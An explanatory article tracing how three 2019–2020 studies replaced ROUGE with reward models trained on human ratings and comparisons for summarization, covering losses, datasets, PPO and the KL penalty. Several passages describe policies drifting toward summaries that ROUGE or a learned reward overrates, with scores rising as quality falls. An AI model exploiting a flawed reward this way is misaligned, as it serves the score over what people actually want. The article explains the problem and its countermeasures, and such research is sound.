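# Replacing ROUGE with rewards learned from human judgments in summarization, 2019 to 2020

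## ROUGE as a training target and the case for replacing it

Automatic summarizers are programs that condense a text to its main points. Since 2004, researchers have mostly graded them with ROUGE, a family of metrics that score a summary by the words or word sequences it shares with one written by a person. From about 2015, some researchers also used ROUGE as a training target, adjusting the summarizer to raise its score. In three studies from 2019 and 2020, researchers instead collected people's judgments of summaries, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and trained summarizers to get high scores from that model. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

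### Learning from reference summaries

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes two broad kinds of summarizer. An extractive summarizer copies passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. An abstractive one may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as a person writing an abstract would. Extraction is easier because copied sentences are already grammatical and mostly accurate, but it does not allow paraphrase or generalization.

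Most abstractive summarizers are language models. A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. To write a summary, the model takes in the document, picks a likely first token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker.

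The usual way to train such a model is supervised learning, which needs a large collection of documents that each come with a reference summary, i.e. one that a person wrote. The training program gives the model a document *x* and the first few words of the reference, and checks what probability the model assigns to the word that really comes next. It does this at every position and adds up the penalties:

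$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $w_t$ is the reference's word at position *t*. A word adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers *L* and repeats this over the whole collection, which trains the model to imitate the reference summaries.

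Imitation has known weaknesses. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) emphasizes one called exposure bias. During training the model always continues a person's words, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake leads it into text unlike anything it trained on, and the errors accumulate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds that the loss does not distinguish serious mistakes, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the reference. The loss also trains the model to imitate bad references as strongly as good ones.

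### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning drops the word-by-word comparison. The model writes a complete summary, a scoring rule turns that summary into a single number, and training makes high-scoring summaries more probable. In this setting the summarizer is the policy, meaning a probability distribution over all the summaries it might write for a document. The number is the reward. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for summary *y* of document *x*, the aim is to raise its average over documents and over the summaries that the policy produces:

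$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) uses one such algorithm. For each article, the policy writes two summaries, one by drawing words at random according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most likely word. The algorithm scores both, then makes the words in the random summary more probable if it scored higher and less probable if it scored lower, in proportion to the difference. Because the reward is for the whole summary, it does not show which words raised or lowered the score.

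Reinforcement learning suits ROUGE because it requires only the value of the score. Supervised methods require a slope to follow, and ROUGE doesn't provide one, because it counts matches and a count does not change smoothly when the parameters shift a little. Reinforcement learning does require a sensible starting point, though. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a length of 20, there are $10^{80}$ possible strings, and a policy that chose among them blindly would almost never produce a decent one. Ranzato and colleagues therefore started with a model that had already been trained with supervision and gradually moved to training on a reward, which was ROUGE-2 for summarization and BLEU, a related overlap metric, for translation.

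### What ROUGE measures

Lin developed ROUGE because evaluating summaries by hand took too much labor. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin noted that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly contest for summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE replaced the human judges with a comparison to one or more reference summaries.

ROUGE-N looks at n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. It is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate summary:

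$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{reference n-grams matched in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that list by the length of the reference. All three measure recall, or how much of the reference the candidate recovers. Later papers usually report an F-score, which also counts precision (how much of the candidate has a match), because a summary can raise its recall simply by being long. When the two texts are the same length, recall and the F-score are equal.

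The candidate "the man bit the dog" reverses the event in the reference "the dog bit the man", but it contains every word of the reference, including both uses of "the", so its ROUGE-1 is 5/5, or 1.0. The reference has four word pairs: "the dog", "dog bit", "bit the" and "the man". The candidate lacks only "dog bit", so its ROUGE-2 is 3/4, or 0.75. The longest common subsequence is "the … bit the", three words out of five, so ROUGE-L is 0.6.

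Two further candidates show the opposite failure.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| a dog bit a man | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| a hound sank its teeth into some guy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second candidate is correct but scores no higher than the reversed sentence on any of the three measures. The third is also correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

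Lin knew that ROUGE-2 can miss differences in word order. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score. Lin offered ROUGE-L, which scores them 0.75 and 0.5, as an improvement. Lin's remedy for differences in wording was to use more references. The ROUGE package can score a candidate against several references and keep the best match, which gives different good phrasings a chance of scoring well.

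### Why a good yardstick can be a poor reward

ROUGE still worked well for comparing systems, the job Lin built it for. Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores over many documents, did the same with human scores, and found correlations as high as 0.99 on one set of news summaries, which had 295 summaries per system. Chance differences in wording largely cancel over that many documents, because a system that loses points on one article for writing "hound" gains points on another where its vocabulary happens to match.

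Training requires a different comparison, which is between a couple of summaries of the same document to determine which is better. Suppose the policy's most likely sentence is "a dog bit a man" and the randomly sampled one is "the man bit the dog". With ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2 as the reward, the algorithm makes the false sentence more probable. With ROUGE-L, the two sentences score the same and nothing changes.

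Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, center their case against ROUGE on the finding that it ranks systems reliably but its scores for individual summaries are only weakly related to human ratings. Most large datasets worsen the problem because they supply only one reference per document, which rules out Lin's remedy of using several. Böhm and colleagues also point out that a reward can be narrower in scope than a metric, which should rank summaries of every quality, from different genres and by different methods. A reward mainly has to distinguish the best summaries from mediocre and bad ones, and it needs to work for only one task.

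Training also averages over thousands of updates, so random errors in ROUGE should partly cancel out there too. Errors that always go in the same direction do not cancel, and the policy can drift toward summaries that ROUGE overrates. Lin's correlations provide little evidence that ROUGE is a reliable training target, because the systems behind the figure of 0.99 dated from 2002, before the ROUGE package was released, and nobody had trained them to maximize it.

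By 2017, Paulus and colleagues had trained a summarizer on ROUGE-L alone. It had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of their models on news articles, but human raters gave it 4.18 out of 10 for readability, against 6.76 for the supervised version. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences, a problem that combining the ROUGE reward with the supervised loss largely fixed.

Replacing ROUGE was not the only possible fix, and overlap rewards have the advantage of needing no human raters. Work on them continues, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) presents a faster implementation of BLEU meant for use as a reward during training.

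### The two datasets

CNN/Daily Mail consists of online news articles. *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (2020) explains that its reference summaries are bulleted highlights written by the news editors. Researchers typically join the bullets into one text. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 articles for training and 11,490 for testing. Articles average 781 tokens and summaries average 56.

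The dataset favors copying. *Newsroom* (2018) reports that the dataset's summaries are strongly biased toward extraction, and news stories tend to put the main facts first. See and colleagues compared their models with lead-3, a baseline that returns the first three sentences of the article. Lead-3 scored 40.34 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, and their best model scored 39.53.

The other dataset, TL;DR, is named after the internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". It holds about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who wrote it. The subjects are everyday and the prose is informal. Stiennon and colleagues preferred it to CNN/Daily Mail for training, mainly because simple copying does so well on the news articles.

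"Learning to summarize from human feedback" filtered the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts before training on it. It removed duplicates, posts over 512 tokens, posts on certain topics such as suicide, and posts from forums that a general reader might not follow, which left 287,790 posts. Keeping only posts whose reference summary had between 24 and 48 tokens (very roughly 20 to 35 words) reduced this to 123,169. People may prefer a summary just because it is longer and covers more, and the narrow range keeps that effect small. References under 16 tokens were also usually poor. The smaller set was used for supervised training, while reinforcement learning could use the larger one because a learned reward needs no reference.

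More than half of the posts in the resulting dataset come from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds concern relationships. The task differs from the TL;DR task in the 2019 OpenAI study, which allowed summaries of up to 75 tokens, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

### The three studies

Böhm and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, asked whether a reward learned from human ratings could guide a summarizer to better summaries than ROUGE does. They trained the reward on ratings from an earlier project, in which crowd workers had rated 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The reward takes the document and the candidate summary as input and does not use a reference summary.

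In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI independently published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Researchers had previously learned rewards from human judgments mostly in simulated environments, and Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know if the approach would work for natural language when starting from a large pretrained model (a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters). They tried it on four tasks. Two were continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and two were summarizing CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR. They collected comparisons rather than ratings, with a paid labeler picking the best of four texts.

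Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI and including six of the same authors, returned to the problem in 2020 and studied only summarization. They used larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters) and took much more care with the labelers' work. They asked whether training on human comparisons could produce better summaries than supervised training, and how far they could optimize a policy for a learned reward before the reward stopped being a useful guide. OpenAI presented the project as safety research, a test of ways to bring a model's training objective closer to what people want from it. Summarization suited the test because it is hard to say what makes a summary good without asking people.

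## Learning a reward from human ratings and comparisons

A reward model takes a document and a candidate summary and returns a number that estimates how highly people would judge the summary. Training one is again supervised learning, but the model learns to predict human judgments instead of the next word of a reference summary. Böhm and colleagues used ratings of single summaries, while Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used labelers' choices among several summaries of the same document.

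### Earlier learned rewards

Researchers had already fitted scoring functions to human judgments of summaries, mostly to build better evaluation metrics. Böhm and colleagues used one by Peyrard and Gurevych (2018) as a baseline. It is a regression that predicts the scores human assessors gave to summaries at the Text Analysis Conference in 2008 and 2009. It uses hand-designed features, such as how far the word frequencies in the summary diverge from those in the documents. Böhm and colleagues reported that metrics of this type did slightly better than ROUGE when their features included ROUGE itself, and worse than ROUGE when they did not use a reference summary.

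Böhm's Darmstadt co-authors Gao, Meyer and Gurevych built *APRIL* (2018), an interactive system for summarizing several documents at once. It has a user compare pairs of summaries, fits a ranking of the possible summaries to the answers, and uses reinforcement learning to search for a summary near the top of that ranking. Simulated users gave most of the answers in the experiments. In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (2019), they extended the system and tested it with real people, who could easily give reliable preferences. But the system had to learn from scratch for each set of documents, so the answers did not produce a reward that worked on new sets.

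Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, learned a reward that carried over to new documents, but from ROUGE rather than human judgments. For each set of news articles, they generated 3,000 random extractive summaries, computed ROUGE-1 plus twice ROUGE-2 for each, and fitted a linear function of hand-designed features to the resulting ranking. They then used this function in place of ROUGE on articles that had no reference summary.

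They also proved that the errors of the two stages add up. Suppose the learned ranking puts every summary within ε places of its true position, and reinforcement learning finds a policy whose summaries average within δ places of the top of the learned ranking. Then those summaries average within ε + δ places of the true top. The condition on the learned ranking is hard to meet because it covers every possible summary, including kinds missing from the training sample. Since the "true" ranking in these experiments came from ROUGE, a perfect fit would have reproduced ROUGE's faults.

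### The rating data

Böhm and colleagues reused ratings from Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang's *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), which tried to make evaluating systems cheaper by combining human ratings with automatic metrics. The ratings covered 500 news articles, each with a reference summary and four summaries from systems by See and colleagues and by Paulus and colleagues. Crowd workers rated each summary's fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale, at a cost of about $0.15 per summary.

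The two studies describe the data differently. Chaganty and colleagues number the scale 1 to 3 and Böhm and colleagues number it −1 to 1, but this makes no substantive difference. The number of workers per summary matters more because the ratings were noisy. Böhm and colleagues report five, while Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three. For overall quality, Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the variance between workers rating the same summary was 0.28, equal to the variance in quality between summaries, so half of the variance in single ratings was noise. Averaging over five workers would reduce the noise to about a sixth of the total variance, while averaging over two or three would leave it at a third or a quarter.

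A more serious limitation is that Chaganty and colleagues set out to measure language quality and left evaluating the choice of content to future work. The workers apparently rated each summary without seeing the article, so a fluent summary that misreported the story could have received top ratings. Böhm and colleagues' reward model received the article as input, but these ratings provided little training signal for checking the summary against it.

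Chaganty and colleagues reported that metrics learned from human judgments had trouble scoring systems they were not fitted to. A reward model also has to score such systems, because the summarizer changes during training.

### Two ways to fit the same ratings

Böhm and colleagues tried two losses on the averaged ratings. One is the mean squared error, the average of $(R^* - R)^2$, where $R^*$ is the human rating and $R$ is the model's score. This loss trains the model to reproduce the ratings themselves.

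The other loss uses only the order of the ratings. Five summaries make ten pairs per article, or at most 5,000 pairs in all, since a pair with equal ratings contributes nothing. If the model gives two summaries the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the summary people actually preferred.

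If the model scores two summaries 1.2 and 0.7, the difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 that people prefer the first. If they did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If they preferred the second, the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. Training then raises the score of the preferred summary and lowers the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer, so it is 0.38 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. When the model already scores the preferred summary three points higher, the gradient is only about 0.05.

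The two losses can disagree about which model is better. Suppose people gave two summaries average ratings of 1.0 and 0.6.

| Predicted scores | Mean squared error | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.85 (wrong order) | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 (right order) | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Squared error favors the first model because its predictions are closer to the ratings, while the pairwise loss favors the second because it ranks the summaries correctly. A policy needs the correct ranking to move toward the better of two summaries. Böhm and colleagues found that the pairwise loss generally gave the better reward, and they used that reward to train their summarizers. However, the pairwise loss ignores the size of the gap between ratings. It treats average ratings of 0.8 and 0.6 as the same preference as 1 and −1, although with ratings this noisy, the smaller gap may easily favor the worse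 summary.

The formula for the probability is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one with the better behavior. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the task's real reward. Christiano and colleagues likened the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Christiano and his coauthor Amodei later worked on both OpenAI summarization studies.

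The 2017 version also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people chose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never falls below 0.05, so a single answer can add at most −log 0.05, or 3.0, to the loss. Under the plain formula, an answer that contradicts a score difference of 10 adds 10. OpenAI's two summarization studies used the plain formula, which makes a reward model more sensitive to mistaken labels.

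### Why the scores need an anchor

The pairwise formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 give the same probability, 0.62, as scores of 1.2 and 0.7, so the comparisons cannot determine whether a typical summary should score 1 or 100. Fitting ratings with squared error avoids this ambiguity because the ratings fix the scale.

Researchers therefore set the reward's level by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over summaries written by the starting language model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs to make the reference summaries average 0, so a positive score means the reward model rates a summary above the average reference.

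Shifting every reward by the same constant preserves the differences between them, which can still be read as odds. For example, when Stiennon and colleagues cleaned the TL;DR dataset, the reference summaries they removed scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6 to 1, in favor of the kept summaries, which is a probability of 0.62. Rescaling the variance stretches or shrinks every difference, so a gap of 0.5 may no longer correspond to that probability.

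Fixing the average score over the whole dataset still does not fully determine the scores. Because people only compared summaries of the same document, adding 3 to every score for one post and subtracting 3 from every score for another would leave the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore do not establish that a summary of one post is better than a summary of another. This does little harm when training a policy, since the policy has to choose among summaries of a given document.

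### Choosing among four summaries, then two

Ziegler and colleagues offered four summaries at a time because reading the document takes a while, and with four candidates the labeler gets more use out of each reading. The probability that the labeler picks summary *b* extends the pairwise formula to four scores:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

This expression is called a softmax. If the four scores are 1.2, 0.7, 0 and 0, the probabilities are about 45%, 27%, 14% and 14%. If a rater chooses the first summary, we learn that it beat each of the other three, but not how those three compare with one another. Ziegler and colleagues wrote their loss as the average of $\log P(b)$ without a minus sign, so as printed it should be maximized.

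Ziegler and colleagues trained models with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 of these labels for each of the two summarization datasets. They collected most of the labels while the policy was training, so that the reward model could learn from the policy's current summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to comparing pairs of summaries and used the same pairwise loss as Böhm and colleagues, but on comparisons that people had made directly. Their final dataset has 64,832 comparisons of TL;DR summaries. This is only slightly more than the 60,000 choices from 2019, each of which covered four summaries, so the number of labels does not explain why the later study went better.

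Labelers marked each comparison on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The loss uses only which summary the labeler preferred. Stiennon and colleagues found that including the hesitant answers gave a more accurate reward model than leaving them out.

The summaries came from many sources, chosen as the project went along. About 44% of the comparisons were between a reference summary and a model's summary. Most of the rest were between two model summaries, often random samples from the same model. Slightly under a quarter of all comparisons included at least one summary from a policy trained with an earlier reward model. Each new reward model trained on all the labels collected by then, about 10,800 for the first.

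### From frozen features to whole language models

With only 2,500 rated summaries, Böhm and colleagues kept most of their reward model fixed. They used BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, to turn the article and the summary into two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. A small network with one hidden layer took both embeddings and returned the score. They trained only this network on the ratings. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the average article is longer, so they passed long texts through it in overlapping windows.

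They compared BERT with two simpler encoders. One passed word embeddings through a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, and then through a recurrent network, which reads the sentences in sequence. The other replaced the convolutional network with several kinds of average over the word embeddings. They also tried a more constrained design called SimRed, which scores a summary by how similar its sentences are to the article's (weighted 0.85), minus a penalty for how similar they are to each other (weighted 0.15). This builds in the idea that a summary should be informative and not repeat itself. BERT with the small network and the pairwise loss gave the best results overall.

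*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) also fitted a reward to human ratings, but on a much smaller scale. The reward is a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and two scores from a question-answering model. A program turns sentences from the article into questions by blanking out names, and the model tries to fill in the blanks using only the summary. One score measures how well the model's answers match the missing names, and the other is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

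To set the weights, Scialom and colleagues used ratings that people had given to summaries from Paulus and colleagues' systems. They give the sample size as 100 in one passage and 50 in another. They fitted a regression to predict the geometric mean of readability and relevance, which is high only when a summary does well on both. The resulting weights were 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 0.64 for the match and 2.27 for the probability. Human judgment determined these three weights, but the ROUGE-L part still required a reference summary. The method therefore falls between a designed metric and a reward model that learns from people what to look for.

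Both OpenAI studies trained the whole network on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues copied their GPT-2 language model, keeping what it had learned about language, and added a randomly initialized linear layer that turns its final embedding into a single score. Stiennon and colleagues did the same with larger models, but copied their supervised summarizer, which had also learned what TL;DR summaries look like.

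A network of that size could memorize about 60,000 labels, so in both studies the model went through them only once each time it trained. Stiennon and colleagues used 64 comparisons per update, so one pass took roughly 1,000 updates. The result also depended partly on the random starting values of the new layer and the order of the data, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the one that did best on comparisons held out from training.

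Ziegler and colleagues also tried to make the policy and the reward model share one network, which would have saved computation and might have helped the reward model keep up with the policy. They failed because the policy trained on two million summaries and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, and repeating the labels often enough to keep pace led to overfitting.

| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
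|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Rating on a three-point scale | Best of four | Better of two |
| Amount | 2,500 rated summaries | Up to 60,000 choices per dataset | 64,832 comparisons |
| Loss | Squared error or pairwise | Four-way softmax | Pairwise |
| Network | Small network on frozen BERT | Language model, 774 million parameters | Supervised summarizer, 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters |

### Why comparisons displaced ratings

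Ziegler and colleagues started with ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice between summaries because it also indicates how good a summary is. In practice, good labelers often used the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting before they could go into one dataset. Labelers' standards also shifted as the policy changed and they got used to its summaries, so a 7 from late in training did not mean the same as a 7 from the beginning.

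Ratings also made careless work hard to catch. If most honest scores are 7 or 8, a labeler who enters 7 every time looks fairly reliable. When labelers instead choose among four summaries, one who picks at random matches a trusted answer only a quarter of the time. Chaganty and colleagues had already found that workers gave noisier ratings on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, and that planted test questions did not help because the right rating for them was a matter of opinion.

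Most of the evidence for comparisons is practical experience of this kind, and controlled tests favor them less clearly. Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward to comparisons and another to exact scores. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, whose rewards varied widely in size, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. A program supplied the judgments, so the test measured how easy each kind of data is to fit, not how consistently people can provide it. In Ziegler and colleagues' tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. The main argument for comparisons is therefore that people give them more consistently than scores.

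Comparisons have their own weakness, because they record which summary a labeler chose but not why. Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of the post but got a point wrong, and the other was accurate but missed the gist. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. The score difference that best fits this split is log(4/3), or about 0.29. A small gap can therefore mean either that two summaries are about equally good or that people disagree about which kind of fault is worse. Most comparisons in the dataset had only one label, so training usually treated one labeler's choice as the correct answer even where others would have disagreed.

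Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking for something less ambiguous, such as a description of what is wrong with a summary or a corrected version. Chaganty and colleagues had already tried corrections, measuring quality by how much workers had to edit a summary. The ratio of variance between workers to variance between summaries was 0.36 for edits, compared with 1.00 for ratings of overall quality. Editing raised the cost from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary, and none of the three studies trained a reward on these edits.

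## Training a summarizer against the learned reward

Each study also needed an optimizer, a procedure that uses the reward model's scores to change what the summarizer writes. Böhm and colleagues added their reward to two existing systems that build a summary one sentence at a time. In both OpenAI studies, a language model builds the summary one token at a time. This allows far more possible summaries, including ones the reward model overrates.

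### Building a summary from sentences

One of the two systems, NeuralTD, is extractive. Gao and colleagues had developed it from a 2012 system by Ryang and Abekawa. NeuralTD starts with an empty draft and adds sentences from the article. A neural network *V* estimates how good and how promising each possible next draft is, and a softmax turns these values into probabilities for drawing the next sentence. If three candidate sentences lead to drafts with values of 2, 1 and 0, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. The reward arrives only when the program ends the summary, because Böhm and colleagues assumed that the reward model could accurately score only complete summaries. Training adjusts *V* to better predict that final reward from earlier drafts, so the program becomes more likely to choose sentences that tend to lead to high-scoring summaries.

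NeuralTD trains separately on each test article, whereas most reinforcement learning summarizers learn one policy from a training set and apply it to new articles. Training on a test article requires a reward that works without a reference summary, because a new article does not have one. Earlier systems of this kind used rough substitutes, such as the ROUGE overlap between the summary and the article, and performed far worse than systems with a single trained policy. The learned reward suits this approach because it does not need a reference summary.

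Böhm and colleagues also gave NeuralTD a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They tried bonuses from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.5 by reading the resulting summaries. Since the first three sentences make a strong summary on CNN/Daily Mail, some of NeuralTD's performance may come from this bonus rather than from the human ratings.

The other system, ExtAbsRL (Chen and Bansal, 2018), has an extractor that selects sentences and an abstractor that rewords them. The original version rewarded the extractor for the ROUGE-L match between each new sentence and the corresponding reference sentence, and then for the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Böhm and colleagues replaced both with their learned reward. The extractor receives the change in the summary's score for each added sentence, and the score of the whole summary at the end.

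Suppose a summary scores 0.4 with one sentence, 0.9 with two and 0.7 with three. The extractor receives a reward of 0.5 for adding the second sentence and a penalty of 0.2 for adding the third, so it gets direct evidence about each choice. However, the reward model must score unfinished summaries, although people had rated only finished ones. This conflicts with the assumption behind NeuralTD's single reward at the end.

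Only the extractor learned from the reward. Böhm and colleagues left the abstractor unchanged after its supervised training in rewording sentences, so a better reward could change which sentences it received but not how it reworded them. They also made the system stop adding sentences once the summary had 1.2 times as many tokens as the reference, roughly the length the original ExtAbsRL produced. Unlike the reward, this limit required a reference summary.

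### Choosing one token at a time

In the OpenAI studies, each token is an action chosen from the model's vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2. The reward model scores the summary only once it is complete.

Ziegler and colleagues mostly started from GPT-2 with no supervised training on summaries, and trained on two million sampled summaries. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summarizer and trained on one million. A policy also has to learn to finish within the length limit. Ziegler and colleagues cut each summary at a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without a line break in that range. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) gave the same reward to summaries without an end marker in their open reproduction of the 2020 study, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They suspect that Stiennon and colleagues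 did so too.

Both OpenAI studies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested on simulated robots and Atari games. One round of training works as follows:

1. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts (512 in the 2019 summarization runs, and 256 for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in 2020).
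2. The reward model scores each summary.
3. For each token, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the summary turned out than expected before the policy chose that token.
4. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

Writing the summaries takes a lot of computation, so both studies made four passes over each batch rather than discarding it after one. But the advantages were estimated for the policy that wrote the summaries, and they become less accurate as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same data often changed a policy so much that they ruined it.

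PPO limits this with a clip. Let *q* be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary, and let *A* be its advantage. PPO tries to increase the average of

$$\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any *q* below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any *q* above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Huang and colleagues used ε = 0.2, the value that had worked best for Schulman and colleagues. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and its advantage is positive. Within this batch, raising the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.08.

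Taking the minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If a token has a positive advantage but updates to other tokens have pushed its probability down to 0.07, *q* is 0.7. The unclipped term, 0.7*A*, is then smaller than the clipped one, 0.8*A*, so the formula uses the unclipped term and the next update can raise the probability again. The clip therefore removes the incentive to overshoot without preventing the policy from correcting mistakes.

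Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. The objective averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. These tests did not involve language, but PPO has since become common in language work. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as a computationally light approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy. An earlier algorithm, TRPO, needed more computation to enforce such a limit.

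### Working out which tokens helped

PPO estimates advantages using a second network called the value function, which predicts the reward still to come from the post and an unfinished summary. If it predicts 0.5 before a token and 0.9 after it, the token appears to have improved the summary by 0.4. At the last token, the real reward replaces the prediction.

These predictions can be wrong, so the advantage also includes the changes that follow later tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones. Stiennon and colleagues multiplied the weight by 0.95 for each token, so a change 20 tokens later counts 36% as much as an immediate one. The value function thus spreads a single score over the whole summary. Huang and colleagues observed that after training, the value function works much like a reward model for individual tokens.

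Ziegler and colleagues had the policy and value function share one network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own parameters because training a shared network to predict rewards could damage the policy's language ability early on. In their test, separate networks reached clearly higher reward-model scores than a shared one, but the test did not measure whether people preferred the summaries. Separation also let them start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which could already recognize a good summary to some degree. However, separate networks take more memory.

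### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

The clip limits movement in one round but not over a whole run. If a token's probability rose by 20% every round, it could go from 0.001 to near certainty in about 38 rounds, and one million summaries in batches of 256 make about 3,900 rounds. Both OpenAI studies therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score *r*:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

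The fraction compares the probability of summary *y* under the current policy with its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is natural, so it is measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.7.

Suppose the reward model gives a summary a score of 2.0 and the log ratio is 14 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.7 and the full reward is 1.3. A ratio of 14 nats means that the policy is about 1.2 million times as likely as the starting model to write that summary. A 40-token summary reaches this ratio if each token is, on average, 1.4 times as likely as under the starting model. The average log ratio over the summaries that the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy with β = 0.05, and its KL divergence from the starting model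 was 14 nats.

A summary's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so Huang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token and added the reward model's score only at the end marker.

The penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on one way of summarizing a post, so it can still try alternatives. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. If the penalty is too weak, the scores can keep rising while the summaries get worse. In the 2019 style tasks, labelers judged only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

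Both studies took the idea from work by Jaques and colleagues. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues trained a model on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. They did not trust the rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. Earlier methods, including Ranzato and colleagues' ROUGE training, used supervised learning only as a starting point, so reinforcement learning could overwrite what the model had learned. *Sequence Tutor* therefore kept a fixed copy of the original model and penalized divergence from it, a method adapted from KL control, a branch of control theory. Listeners rated its melodies as more pleasing than the original model's. The paper also applied the method to generating drug-like molecules.

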